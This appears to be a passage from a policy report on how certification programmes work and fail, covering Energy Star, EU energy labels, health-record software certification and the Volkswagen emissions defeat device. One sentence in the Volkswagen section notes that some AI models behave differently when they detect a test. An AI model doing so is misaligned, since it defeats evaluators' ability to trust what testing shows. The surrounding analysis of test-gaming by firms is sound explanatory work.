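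The figures in Houde's paper do not support its conclusion that firms capture most or all of the money that certified refrigerators save their owners. The more efficient refrigerator in a pair saved about $100 over its life and the average price was about $1,000, so the savings were worth about 10 per cent of the price, not Houde's benchmark of 1 per cent. An extra retail markup of 1 to 3 per cent takes up to a third of the savings. Manufacturers may take a further share through the wholesale price.

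A premium at least gives makers a reason to redesign, because the firm that pays for better insulation also sets the price. The coffee premiums, by contrast, did not get from the co-operative to the farm. Setting the price would also let makers pass the cost of the programme on to shoppers if they were charged for it. In Houde's simulation, a licensing fee of $10 per certified refrigerator would raise about $65 million a year, more than the $57.4 million a year that the government spent on the whole programme from 2008 to 2011, and shoppers would bear nearly all of the fee.

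### When the threshold tightens

The best evidence on tightening requirements comes from clothes washers. In *Appliance Efficiency Standards and Price Discrimination*, Spurlock (2013) examined the changes of January 2004 and January 2007, when the Energy Star threshold and the legal minimum both became stricter on the same day. Spurlock had monthly sales data for 699 washer models, with dryers and room air conditioners, whose rules did not change, as comparison groups.

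The average price of a washer did not shift detectably at the 2004 or 2007 change, but individual models became cheaper. A given model's price fell by about $37 at the first change and $13 at the second. Prices then went on falling faster than before, by roughly $3 to $7 a month. The 2004 drop shows up in comparison with both air conditioners and dryers, but the 2007 drop is clear only in comparison with air conditioners.

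When efficiency rules for washers became stricter, prices fell most for the models just above the cheapest. In a fully competitive market, those prices should have held steady or risen, since efficient machines cost more to build. Spurlock's explanation is that makers had kept their cheap washers less efficient than necessary so that shoppers willing to pay for efficiency would buy a more expensive model. When the law forces the cheap washers to improve, makers must cut prices on the models just above them to keep those shoppers.

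Makers also brought out more models at the most efficient end, as this theory predicts, because doing so restores the gap between cheap and expensive machines. In 2004 they modified and reissued many existing washers, which suggests that cheap improvements were available. They did less of this in 2007.

The average washer in Spurlock's data used 714 kWh a year in 2003 and 312 in 2007. The mark does not explain all of this drop, because the legal minimum changed on the same dates and also forced improvement. In 2001 the government decided that the mark's efficiency threshold at the time would become the legal minimum in 2007. Makers that had ignored the mark would then have to meet that threshold or stop selling machines that fell short. The eco-labels on timber and palm oil had no such way to affect producers who stayed out.

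Regular revision may also lead firms to hold back improvements. The EPA looks at the products on sale when it sets a threshold, so a maker that releases a very efficient refrigerator helps make the next threshold harder for its own products to meet. Houde raises this possibility, which would also help explain why so few models beat the threshold.

### The mark and the exact figure

Shoppers can calculate a refrigerator's running cost from its EnergyGuide label and the local electricity price, or they can use Energy Star certification as a shortcut. Houde's 2018 study used about 137,000 refrigerator purchases by homeowners to estimate how many people do each.

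Houde used shifts in sales to estimate the share of three types of shopper at three levels of household income. Shoppers who compare running costs will choose differently where electricity is expensive. Those who rely on the mark will turn away from a model that loses it, but will treat all certified models as equally efficient. The rest respond only to price and to features such as size.

| Household income | Compare running costs | Rely on the mark | Ignore energy use |
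|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| Over $100,000 | 56% | 17% | 27% |

A minority of shoppers relied on the mark. Those in the lowest income group would pay $163 extra for it, and those in the other two groups more than $400, beyond what they could expect to save on electricity. Houde suggests that these shoppers may enjoy buying something green, or may assume that a certified refrigerator is better in other ways.

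The mark can improve the choices of people who would otherwise ignore energy use, but it can also give people who would have worked out the energy costs themselves a reason not to. Houde calls this second effect crowding out. He simulated removing the mark while keeping the same refrigerators at the same prices, and found that shoppers were slightly better off without it, by about $5 on average in the two lower income groups and $12 in the highest. These figures treat the extra money that people pay for the mark itself as a mistake. When Houde assumed that people valued the mark only for the typical energy saving, the loss from having it shrank to between $0.60 and $3.

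The loss is small, a few dollars on a $1,300 refrigerator, and the evidence for it is indirect because Houde did not observe a market without the mark. In the model, adding a simple option always reduces the share of shoppers who compare exact costs, so the data determine only the size of the reduction. The result is better evidence that a simple mark competes with detailed information than that Energy Star harms shoppers. Any registry that publishes both a pass mark and full test results faces the same competition.

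### What the market would have looked like without it

Estimates of the electricity saved by Energy Star depend on assumptions about what makers would have sold without it. Suppose the legal limit is 500 kWh a year and three certified models use 400, 400 and 360 kWh. Measured against the limit, they save 340 kWh a year together. But if their makers would have sold models using 420, 440 and 360 kWh without the mark, the saving is 60 kWh. If the third maker would instead have sold a 320 kWh model to shoppers who compared running costs, the saving is only 20 kWh.

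Houde's 2013 draft tested this with a simulation of the refrigerator market in which firms choose both the price and the efficiency of their products. Without the mark, most models moved to the legal limit, but a few very efficient ones remained and took about 35 per cent of sales. The average refrigerator sold used 43 kWh a year more than with the mark, or about 8 per cent. If Houde had assumed that every model would sit at the legal limit, the increase would have been 104 kWh. Across the 9 million refrigerators sold in a year, the mark's estimated saving is about 390 million kWh a year, compared with 940 million under that assumption. Firms received almost all the economic gain from the mark, about $886 million a year in extra profit.

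The simulated saving also depended on the threshold. A mark set 5 per cent below the legal limit saved only 2 kWh per refrigerator, and one set 25 per cent below saved 57 kWh. At 35 per cent, the market used slightly more electricity than with no mark. This broadly fits the simple model, in which a very lax threshold requires almost no improvement and most makers cannot meet a very strict one.

Five years later, *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion about energy. In the new simulation, removing the mark again produced more refrigerators at the legal limit, but it also produced more that far exceeded the Energy Star threshold. The second effect was larger, so overall efficiency rose. Consumers in every income group were better off without the mark, and those with high incomes in places with expensive electricity gained most. Firms tended to profit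 slightly from the mark.

There were already signs in the 2013 draft that the result could reverse. Removing the mark cut average electricity use by 11 kWh when Houde assumed that efficiency cost about a third as much to build, and by 15 kWh when Houde halved the value that shoppers placed on the mark. Both changes were well within the margin of error. In the 2022 paper, Houde estimated the cost of efficiency from the matched pairs of refrigerators and got less than half the figure behind the 2013 saving, which favours the 2022 conclusion. However, the 2022 simulation also found that a $50 fee on certified refrigerators would raise average electricity use by 13 kWh, which suggests that the mark does save energy. This doesn't settle the matter, because a fee makes efficient models more expensive as well as discouraging certification.

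It is therefore uncertain whether Energy Star raises or lowers electricity use for refrigerators, one of the products researchers have studied most closely. Any official total of energy savings will be too high if it assumes that makers would otherwise have offered only the legal minimum efficiency.

### Grades instead of a single mark

When the only threshold is 400 kWh, a maker at 360 has no reason to improve, but a graded label could give it one. Suppose a second grade at 350 kWh is worth a further $40, and each kWh saved costs $1. The maker at 360 would spend $10 to gain $40. A maker at 395 would have to spend $45, so it would stay where it is. Adding grades puts more makers within reach of a threshold, and products cluster at each one.

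The European Union grades appliances by letter. Refrigerator sales were scattered across efficiency levels before the EU introduced the label, then shifted towards the thresholds for its classes, according to *Evolving the EU Energy Label*, a review by the appliance-efficiency organisation CLASP. The EU also requires makers to register their products in a database, whereas the Energy Star list contains only products that passed.

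*How effective are EU minimum energy performance standards and energy labels* (2021) estimated the effects of changes to the label and the legal minimum that came into force in 2010 and 2011. In the eight countries studied, the two policies together raised the market share of refrigerators and fridge-freezers graded A+ or better by about 15 to 38 percentage points. As with the American washers, the estimate cannot show how much of the change came from the label and how much from the legal minimum.

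Grades only work as intended if buyers distinguish between them. Houde cites a study by Alberini, Filippini and Bareit of Swiss cars graded from A to G, which found a price premium only for cars graded A. Those buyers seem to have treated the seven grades as a single pass mark. Grades also become less informative as products improve and more of them reach the top class. The EU first responded by adding A+, A++ and A+++, then in 2021 returned refrigerators and several other appliances to a scale from A to G, aiming to leave the top class empty at first.

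LEED, an American rating for green buildings, awards points for many features and gives buildings one of four grades based on the total. Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini found that buildings' scores cluster at the totals needed for each grade, but a score does not show which features earned the last few points. A builder just short of the Gold grade has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest points available, even if they do little to reduce the building's energy use.

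## Certified health records and diesel cars: products built to pass the test

Doctors and nurses use electronic health record software to keep patients' notes, order drugs and look up test results. No single figure, like a refrigerator's annual electricity use, measures its quality, so a certifier has to test particular functions in particular situations. A developer who knows those situations in advance can prepare the software for them alone.

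The US government launched a certification programme for electronic health record software in 2010. The programme, backed by federal money, helped put electronic records into nearly every hospital, and certified products gained the functions the government asked for. Researchers found much less improvement in how well the products work for their users, and the Justice Department accused several developers of deceiving the certifiers.

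### How software gets onto the list

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), writes the requirements but does not test products itself. Each requirement is called a certification criterion, such as the ability to send a prescription electronically. A developer takes its product to an authorised laboratory, which tests it using an ONC-approved procedure. The developer then applies to an authorised certification body, which reviews the results and decides whether to certify the product. Developers pay for both steps, which raises a question about independence that a later section covers.

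The certification bodies add the products they approve to the Certified Health IT Product List, a public website that they update at least once a week. A product's page shows which criteria it meets and whether it has had compliance problems. The certification bodies must also carry out surveillance, at random or after a complaint. If a listed product fails, its developer has to agree a plan to correct the problem.

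ONC releases draft test procedures for public comment, along with the test data, and laboratories may use only approved procedures. This treats all developers equally, and they know both what to build and what data the laboratory will enter during the test.

Certification is voluntary, but under a 2009 law, the HITECH Act, doctors and hospitals could claim federal payments if they made "meaningful use" of certified software. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 through Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and hospitals could receive millions. The government paid out more than $35 billion in total. From 2015 Medicare cut its fees to those who had not complied.

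The first stage of meaningful use, which began in 2011, required doctors to enter at least one drug order electronically for more than 30 per cent of their patients on medication. Certified software had to calculate such percentages for its users, who reported them to claim the programme's payments.

### What the payments bought

Between 2008 and 2015, the share of American general hospitals with at least a basic electronic record rose from about 9 to 84 per cent. Some of that would have happened anyway. To estimate how much, the health-policy researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals eligible for the payments, before and after the payments began, with psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, which the law excluded. Their 2017 study used the American Hospital Association's annual survey.

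| Average yearly rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records | 2008–10 | 2011–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Not eligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

Annual growth rose by 11 percentage points among the eligible hospitals and by about 3 among the others. Adler-Milstein and Jha estimate the difference at 7.9 points, which is more than half of the eligible hospitals' annual growth after 2010.

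This is the best causal estimate available, but the comparison group is imperfect. Psychiatric hospitals need different software from general hospitals, and general hospitals were already adopting faster before the payments began. If their lead would have widened without federal money, the estimate is too high. The method also cannot separate the effect of the payments from the effect of the certification requirement attached to them. Hospitals might have bought just as many systems if the government had paid for uncertified ones.

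Certification did set a minimum standard for what the money could buy. A hospital could not claim for a system that lacked automatic checks for drug interactions, for instance. According to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*, certified software supported care at more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based doctors by the end of 2023. With coverage that wide, the list cannot have worked mainly by attracting the best developers, as the timber and palm-oil labels did. It was also little help to a hospital choosing between products, because almost every serious competitor was on it.

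Some evidence suggests that patients benefited from the new functions, though it is weaker than the evidence on adoption. In 2018 Adler-Milstein, Jha and Sunny Lin examined how death rates among Medicare patients related to the functions their hospitals had from 2008 to 2013. Each function a hospital added during those years was associated with a fall in its death rate of about 0.2 percentage points a year. Hospitals that had more functions in 2008 started with slightly higher death rates, which then fell as the systems matured. The study does not establish that the software saved lives, because hospitals that added functions may also have been improving in other ways.

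### Certified without the usability evidence

A doctor can prescribe the wrong dose because a menu is confusing, even if the software has every required function. ONC therefore included a certification criterion called safety-enhanced design. Developers had to state which user-centred design process they followed, meaning one that involves users throughout development. They also had to test certain functions with users and report the results, which were to be public.

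In 2015 Raj Ratwani and colleagues, who study human error at MedStar Health, a hospital group, looked for reports on certified products from 50 leading vendors and found 41. Of these reports, 34 per cent did not state a design process, and 63 per cent described tests with fewer than 15 users. Only 22 per cent described tests with at least 15 people who had a clinical background.

These two failures differ in seriousness. Federal guidance only recommended testing with fifteen users, so a vendor that tested with ten had broken no rule. But vendors had to state their design process to be certified, and the certification bodies approved 14 whose reports did not. In revised rules issued the same year, ONC made a minimum number of users compulsory but set it at ten.

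The study examined only paperwork, so a vendor with a poor report might still have designed its product well. In a separate study, Ratwani and colleagues visited 11 vendors and found that some had well-developed processes for user-centred design, while others misunderstood what it was. A buyer could not tell these vendors apart by looking at the list, since they all had the same certificate.

Early in 2016, Ratwani and Hettinger explained to a federal advisory group, in *Written Testimony Provided to the Joint Health Information Technology Policy and Standards*, why the reports were of so little use to buyers. The design statement named the vendor's process but did not show how well the vendor had followed it. Vendors also chose their own tasks, because there was no standard set. Some reports described the tasks in detail, others in a single sentence and others not at all. A high success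 rate could therefore be due to a good product or an easy task.

Vendors also tested products before hospitals had installed and customised them. Customising can change a record system so much that hospital staff never use the version that was certified. Ratwani and Hettinger asked for independent experts to test installed systems using shared tasks. They noted that researchers could not easily get access, and that some vendors prohibited sharing screenshots or publishing known hazards.

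A team led by Ratwani later ran a small test of this kind, published in 2018. Emergency doctors at four hospitals, two using Epic software and two using Cerner, did the same six tasks, such as ordering an X-ray or a course of steroids in gradually falling doses. For some tasks, doctors at one hospital needed about nine times as long and eight times as many clicks as doctors at another. The share of doctors who made an error in the steroid order ranged from 17 to 50 per cent across the hospitals. With only 12 to 15 doctors at each site, the error rates are imprecise, but the differences in time and clicks are too large to be due to chance.

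How often poor design harms patients is hard to measure. In another 2018 study, Jessica Howe, Ratwani and colleagues searched 1.7 million safety reports from health facilities, mostly in Pennsylvania. They found 557 whose wording clearly suggested that a record system's usability had contributed to possible harm. That is 0.03 per cent, but the figure is best read as a minimum, because they counted only reports that named a vendor or product, and a nurse who reports a wrong dose may not think to mention the record system.

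### Do hospital systems catch dangerous drug orders?

The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation founded by large employers to rate hospitals, offers hospitals a test of their installed software. Staff enter invented patients into the system, then enter drug orders for them, some of which would injure or kill a real patient. They record which orders set off a warning. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that the system catches.

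In 2010 Jane Metzger, David Classen and colleagues reported the first results, from 62 hospitals that had volunteered. The systems caught only 53 per cent of the orders that would have been fatal. In 2020 Classen and colleagues reported the scores of 2,314 hospitals over ten years.

| Average share of dangerous orders caught | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and interactions between two drugs | 69.8% | 85.6% |
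| Advanced checks, such as doses unsafe for a patient with failing kidneys | 29.6% | 46.1% |

The average score rose by 12 points during the decade in which certification and the payments transformed the market. In 2018, a third of the dangerous orders still went through without a warning, in hospitals where nearly all the software was certified.

The high scores on basic checks are weak evidence that certification changed the products. Certified products had to be able to warn about allergies and interactions, but scores on basic checks were already much higher than scores on the other checks in 2009, before the programme existed. Both kinds of score then rose by about 16 points. If the certification criteria had driven the improvement, scores should have risen more on the checks they covered. The hospitals were volunteers and the group changed from year to year, so the trend may not hold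 for all American hospitals.

Doctors override most of the warnings they see, so hospitals turn many of them off. The low scores therefore do not prove that the vendors sold bad software. A laboratory can confirm that a product is able to warn about a drug interaction, but whether the warning appears on a ward depends on decisions the hospital makes after the sale, which the certificate does not cover.

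### Software written for the test script

ONC required certified products to identify drugs by standard codes, so that one system could read another's prescriptions. To meet the requirement, a product had to be able to look up any drug in a complete database. In 2017 the Justice Department announced that eClinicalWorks, a large vendor of record software for doctors' offices, would pay $155 million to settle allegations about how it had passed the certification test. According to the department, the company had typed the 16 codes used in the test directly into its software instead of programming it to find any code in the database.

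The department also alleged that the software did not reliably check for drug interactions in some situations, kept inaccurate logs of user actions, and did not let customers move their patients' data to another vendor as the rules required. It said the company had concealed these failings from its certification body and had paid some customers to promote its products. The settlement did not establish liability, and the company did not admit wrongdoing.

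A technician, not the certification system, uncovered the problem. Brendan Delaney noticed faults in the software while working for New York City, which was installing it to manage health care at the Rikers Island jail. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for public money and keep part of what it recovers. He received about $30 million.

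Two similar settlements followed. In 2019 Greenway Health agreed to pay $57 million to settle the department's allegation that it had altered the software used in its test run so that the certification body would believe the product could handle standard medical terms. In 2023 NextGen Healthcare agreed to pay $31 million over allegations that it had passed with the help of an extra program designed only to run the test scripts. The department said the version NextGen sold could not do some of what the test had shown, such as recording certain vital signs.

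The Greenway case shows why customers may not complain. The department alleged that the product miscalculated how many patients had received a summary of their visit, and that Greenway left the error in place so that its customers would continue to qualify for payments. Doctors who receive federal money for using a certified product lose that money if the certificate turns out to be worthless, so they have less reason to complain than shoppers who buy a refrigerator for its low running costs.

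Three settlements among hundreds of developers do not show that rigging was common. They cover only the cases where someone inside or close to the company came forward or investigators found evidence, and nobody knows how many others there were. Prosecution was possible because doctors claimed government money for using certified software. A false certificate therefore led to false claims on the Treasury, which carried penalties far greater than removal from a list.

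#### How much a random test would help

The trick with the 16 codes depended on knowing them in advance. Suppose the software can handle a share *q* of all drug codes, and the laboratory picks *n* codes at random on the day. The software passes with probability *q* to the power *n*. In a random test of 16 codes, software that handles only 16 out of many thousands has practically no chance of passing. Software that handles 90 per cent of codes passes 19 per cent of the time, and software that handles 99 per cent passes 85 per cent of the time.

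A small random draw therefore stops crude cheating, and a larger one exposes software that is merely unreliable. This works for drug codes because testers can draw from a complete list and each answer is right or wrong. Usability has no such list, so testers would need to write realistic tasks and keep changing them. A random draw also cannot catch a product that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently, which is how some diesel cars passed.

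### Cars that recognised the test

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting cars with software that used the steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect laboratory emissions tests. These tests are easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers and the driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds without turning the steering wheel. The cars used their full emissions controls during the test but switched to another mode on the road, where they produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

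The software was in nearly half a million American cars and about 11 million worldwide. With the controls running all the time, each car would have used more fuel, worn its filters faster or needed the extra tank of fluid that cleaner diesels carry. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion with American owners and regulators.

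Researchers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment in the boot. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was generally within it. All three had passed in the laboratory.

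California's regulator and the EPA then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It admitted the truth only when the regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

Seven makers of lorry engines had already agreed in 1998 to spend about $1 billion to settle claims that their software reduced emissions controls during steady motorway driving, which the test did not then cover. The EPA added new tests for lorry engines but continued to certify cars mainly on the familiar laboratory cycle. Some AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, as a later section discusses.

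#### The gap between rated and actual fuel use

Car makers could improve their official fuel figures without illegal software. The European test used until 2017 let them run a car with low-friction tyres on a warm day with the battery fully charged, then declare a figure up to 4 per cent below the one measured.

The ICCT compared official figures with fuel records from more than a million European cars. In 2001 cars produced about 9 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, and by 2015 about 42 per cent more. Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre. Applying each year's gap to the official average gives roughly 185 grams on the road in 2001 and 170 in 2015, a fall of about 15 grams compared with the official 50.

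The timing suggests that the rules were a cause. From about 2008, European governments tied car taxes to the official figure, and the EU prepared to fine makers whose average was too high. Using fuel records from Dutch drivers, Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee found in a 2021 paper that the gap grew sharply as these policies took hold. A better rating had become more valuable, while the cost of getting one through the loopholes had not changed.

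Reynaert and Sallee also concluded that buyers can gain when carmakers game the test. Suppose a rule obliges a maker to cut a car's rating by 20 grams. Real improvements would cost €1,000 and save the owner €700 in fuel over the car's life, while exploiting loopholes would cost €100 and save no fuel. If competition forces the maker to pass on its costs, the buyer of the gamed car pays €900 less and forgoes €700 of fuel savings, ending up €200 better off.

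The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. If the technology had been worth more to drivers than it cost, makers would probably have sold it without a rule. Some buyers are misled into choosing the wrong car, but Reynaert and Sallee found that lower prices outweighed this loss across a wide range of assumptions. The people the rule was meant to protect are the ones who lose, because the carbon dioxide still enters the air.

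This result depends on competition passing savings on to buyers, and on buyers not caring much about what the test measures. It does not fully apply to health records, where doctors buy the software and patients suffer if a drug warning fails. But in both markets, the buyer may have little reason to object when a product is built to pass the test.

#### What Europe changed

From 2017 the EU replaced the old laboratory test with a longer and stricter one, and began testing new models' nitrogen oxide emissions on public roads. The road test has no fixed sequence of speeds, so software has no standard pattern to recognise. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their fuel use, and makers report the readings to the European Commission.

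In its first report on these data, in 2024, the Commission found that petrol and diesel cars produced about 20 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than their new ratings, about half the gap under the old test. Plug-in hybrids produced about 3.5 times their rating, mostly because the official calculation was based on owners charging them far more often than they did. A certifier using only laboratory tests would not have found these gaps.

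### Repairs to the health-record programme

Congress ordered similar fixes to the health-record programme in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and ONC wrote them into rules over the next seven years. The developers most affected were already on the list, so the new duties became conditions for staying certified.

One condition dealt with the secrecy that Ratwani and Hettinger had complained about. Developers may no longer stop customers from discussing how a product performs, apart from limited exceptions to protect legitimate business interests, which gives outsiders a way to learn about faults. Developers must also attest twice a year that they comply with the programme's conditions, but this adds only a signed statement.

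Real-world testing required developers to try their certified products in the kinds of settings where they sell them, and to publish a plan and a report of results every year. It covered only the exchange of data between systems, so a product could pass with confusing menus and missing drug warnings. Each developer wrote its own plan, and ONC asked certification bodies to confirm that the plans and results were complete. This was a much weaker check than the road tests that caught Volkswagen, in which outsiders chose the route.

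Another condition, called Insights, was meant to replace pass-or-fail results with published performance figures. Developers would report, for example, how often patients looked at their own records and how many outside apps drew data from the system. ONC's *HTI-1 Key Dates* (2023) scheduled the measures in stages, with developers reporting all of them by July 2029. Since April 2025, before the first reports were due, ONC has enforced only one of the measures.

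#### Labels for predictive software

The last repair concerned software that predicts what will happen to a patient. Epic, the largest American vendor, sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals used it without any independent evidence of how well it worked. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that, over more than 38,000 hospital stays, the tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, though it issued alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Its overall accuracy score was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic, which had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, disputed the analysis.

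From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule, issued a year earlier, required developers to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied with certified software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known limits, how the developer tested it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. ONC did not set a minimum accuracy, so a developer could meet the disclosure requirement by publishing a poor score.

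### HTI-5 and the position in 2026

The Trump administration proposed large cuts to the programme in December 2025, in a rule known as HTI-5. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. ONC argues that fewer requirements will make it cheaper to enter the market and so give doctors and hospitals more products to choose from.

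The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, as Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports. The proposal would have removed 34. The changes that bear on building to the test are these:

| Requirement | Before HTI-5 | Under the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive tools | 31 facts available to users; risk management | No longer required |
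| Real-world testing | Public plan and results every year | No plans; results for a few data-exchange functions |
| Usability (safety-enhanced design) | Tests with users | Developer attests that it complies |
| Privacy and security | 13 criteria | Kept |

The entries for real-world testing and usability are less certain than the others because they come from Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that relies on trade reporting. If they are right, developers will no longer have to run the tests described in the usability reports, so outsiders will not be able to repeat the 2015 study of those reports for new products. The vendors in that study who tested properly will also lose a way to show it.

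HHS estimates that the whole rule saves $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in present value. Small developers find compliance costs hardest to bear because meeting a criterion costs about the same however many customers a firm has. ONC argued against the labels on predictive tools on three grounds: clinicians rarely opened them, the requirement applied to a limited group of developers, and the Food and Drug Administration and anti-discrimination rules already deal with unsafe algorithms.

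Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Some pointed out that doctors on a ward were never the main readers. A hospital's purchasing and safety committees could use the label to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare the vendor's promises with how the tool performs. Nonalgorithmic adds that many predictive tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review and advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts in their contracts.

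A large hospital group can probably do that, but a small rural hospital may not have the bargaining power. ONC accepted this argument for the privacy and security criteria. It had proposed removing all 13 but kept them after providers warned that vendors would drop the features and that small practices could not insist on them. The same reasoning seems to apply to the labels. One difference is that a missing security feature can expose every patient's records at once, while a hospital can choose not to use a predictive tool that its vendor will not explain.

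Neither side had evidence on whether the labels had made developers build better tools. The requirement will have lasted less than two years, and ONC did not phase it in across developers in a way that allowed a comparison.

The vendors' reaction does not show whether they wanted demanding tests, as Spence's model predicts of strong producers, or ceremonial ones, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed much of the rule and was pleased that ONC had not adopted some of the proposed changes. The only ones it named were changes to the rules against information blocking (obstructing access to patients' data), and ONC has postponed its decision on those. The association did not name any certification criterion that its members wanted to keep.

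ONC intends to rebuild the programme around standard interfaces through which other software can request a patient's data. These are better suited to certification than usability is, because an outside program can request any patient's record at any time and check whether the right data come back. That would make it hard for a developer to prepare only for the test. Certification would then show whether a hospital's software can share a prescription with a pharmacy's, but the hospital would still have to check whether the software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions.

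## Who checks, who pays the checker, and what happens after listing

According to the Justice Department, eClinicalWorks rigged a test it had to pass to get its health-record software certified. Before 2010, most Energy Star products did not need outside testing. Manufacturers submitted their own energy figures, and staff or an automated system approved them. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, began covertly testing what would happen if the figures were false.

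GAO's investigators invented 20 products and four manufacturing companies, which they gave websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), all four companies became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logo before any of their products were approved. Energy Star certified 15 of the products, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

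One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It went through an automated system that flagged only unusual energy figures, and EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read the description. An air cleaner also passed, although the picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Staff queried a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20 per cent more efficient than any similar product on the list, but accepted an email confirming the figure.

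Only four of the 20 products were in categories that required outside verification.

| | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification required (4) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Not required (16) | 14 | 0 | 2 |

Even where the rule existed, it worked only if officials followed up. The investigators claimed that the industry's testing institute had tested their ventilating fan. Officials asked the institute, learned that it had not, and rejected the fan. The form for the air cleaner asked for a safety laboratory's file number. The investigators left it blank and said by email that the product met the standard, and nobody asked the laboratory.

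A listing on the Energy Star website had commercial value even for companies with no products to sell. Two of the fake companies received purchase requests from real ones that had found them there, and one request was for large, repeated orders of power adapters.

The covert test showed how easily a dishonest maker could get listed, but not how many had. According to Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing*, the EPA replied that 98 per cent of the certified products tested in a 2009 review met the requirements, and that manufacturers routinely test their rivals' products and report violations. GAO did not evaluate these later checks, but EPA officials told it that the agency re-tested only products with high sales.

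### Energy Star after the covert test

The agencies reacted quickly, and by 10 April 2010 they had stopped approving products through self-certification and the automated system, according to *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* (Wendt 2010) in the trade publication BuildingGreen. Since 2011 an EPA-recognised laboratory has had to test each product, and an outside certification body has had to review the results before the maker can use the label. EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* reports more than 20 of these bodies and more than 500 laboratories. Some of the testing still happens in manufacturers' own laboratories, under outside supervision.

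The certification bodies also re-test products after listing. Each year they check between 5 and 20 per cent of the products in a category, mostly with units bought off the shelf. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that they must choose at least half of the models at random. They can choose the rest because of earlier failures, high sales or a complaint from a competitor. Manufacturers pay for these re-tests, and the Department of Energy pays for a second set, aimed at products with a history of problems.

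For appliances whose original rating came from several units, the certification body obtains four and tests one. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies* (2024) requires tests of the other three only if the first misses the requirement by 5 per cent or more. Some tolerance is reasonable because no two units are identical, but a maker whose refrigerators all use 4 per cent too much electricity would never trigger the additional tests.

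The certification body refers failures to the EPA, which decides whether to disqualify the model. Makers can dispute the result first. The agency publishes the names of disqualified models and searches online shops for any that still carry the logo. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) gives the totals for 2023:

| | Models re-tested | Models disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 132 | 45 |
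| Everything else | 1,086 | 29 |
| Total | 1,218 | 74 |

For every three lighting products it re-tested, the EPA disqualified about one. For other products, it disqualified fewer than one in every 35 re-tested. Some of the disqualified models may have failed in an earlier year, so the two columns do not match exactly.

The overall compliance rate in 2023 was 94 per cent. In 2012 it was 93 per cent, according to Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013). Both are below the 98 per cent that the EPA reported for 2009, but the later samples include models that the testers picked because they looked suspicious, so the lower rates do not mean that products got worse after the reform. Nobody ran the new tests on the old products, so the figures also cannot show whether the reform improved products.

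Experience with light bulbs suggests that closer checking may change what manufacturers do. From 2013, a brand that sold compact fluorescent bulbs from a factory with a poor record had to submit more of that factory's models for testing and document better quality control there. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Integrity Archive Page*, the disqualification rate for these bulbs then fell "meaningfully". The agency has no comparison group, and the fall could also have come from bad suppliers leaving the programme. Most lighting has since left the programme because the EPA ended the specifications for most bulbs and light fittings in 2024.

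### Choosing and paying the tester

Outside testing removed the easiest form of cheating, but a manufacturer that wants the Energy Star mark still chooses a certification body and pays its fees. Developers of health-record software also choose and pay their certification bodies, which have accepted incomplete usability reports. A certifier that turns down a client loses the renewal fee and perhaps the client's other products, and lenient certifiers gain clients that strict ones have rejected.

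Clients can benefit from shopping around even when every certifier is honest. Suppose a product falls slightly short of the standard but, because measurements vary, has a 20 per cent chance of passing at any one laboratory. If its maker can hide failures from buyers and try again elsewhere, the chance of at least one pass is 36 per cent after two laboratories, 49 per cent after three and 67 per cent after five.

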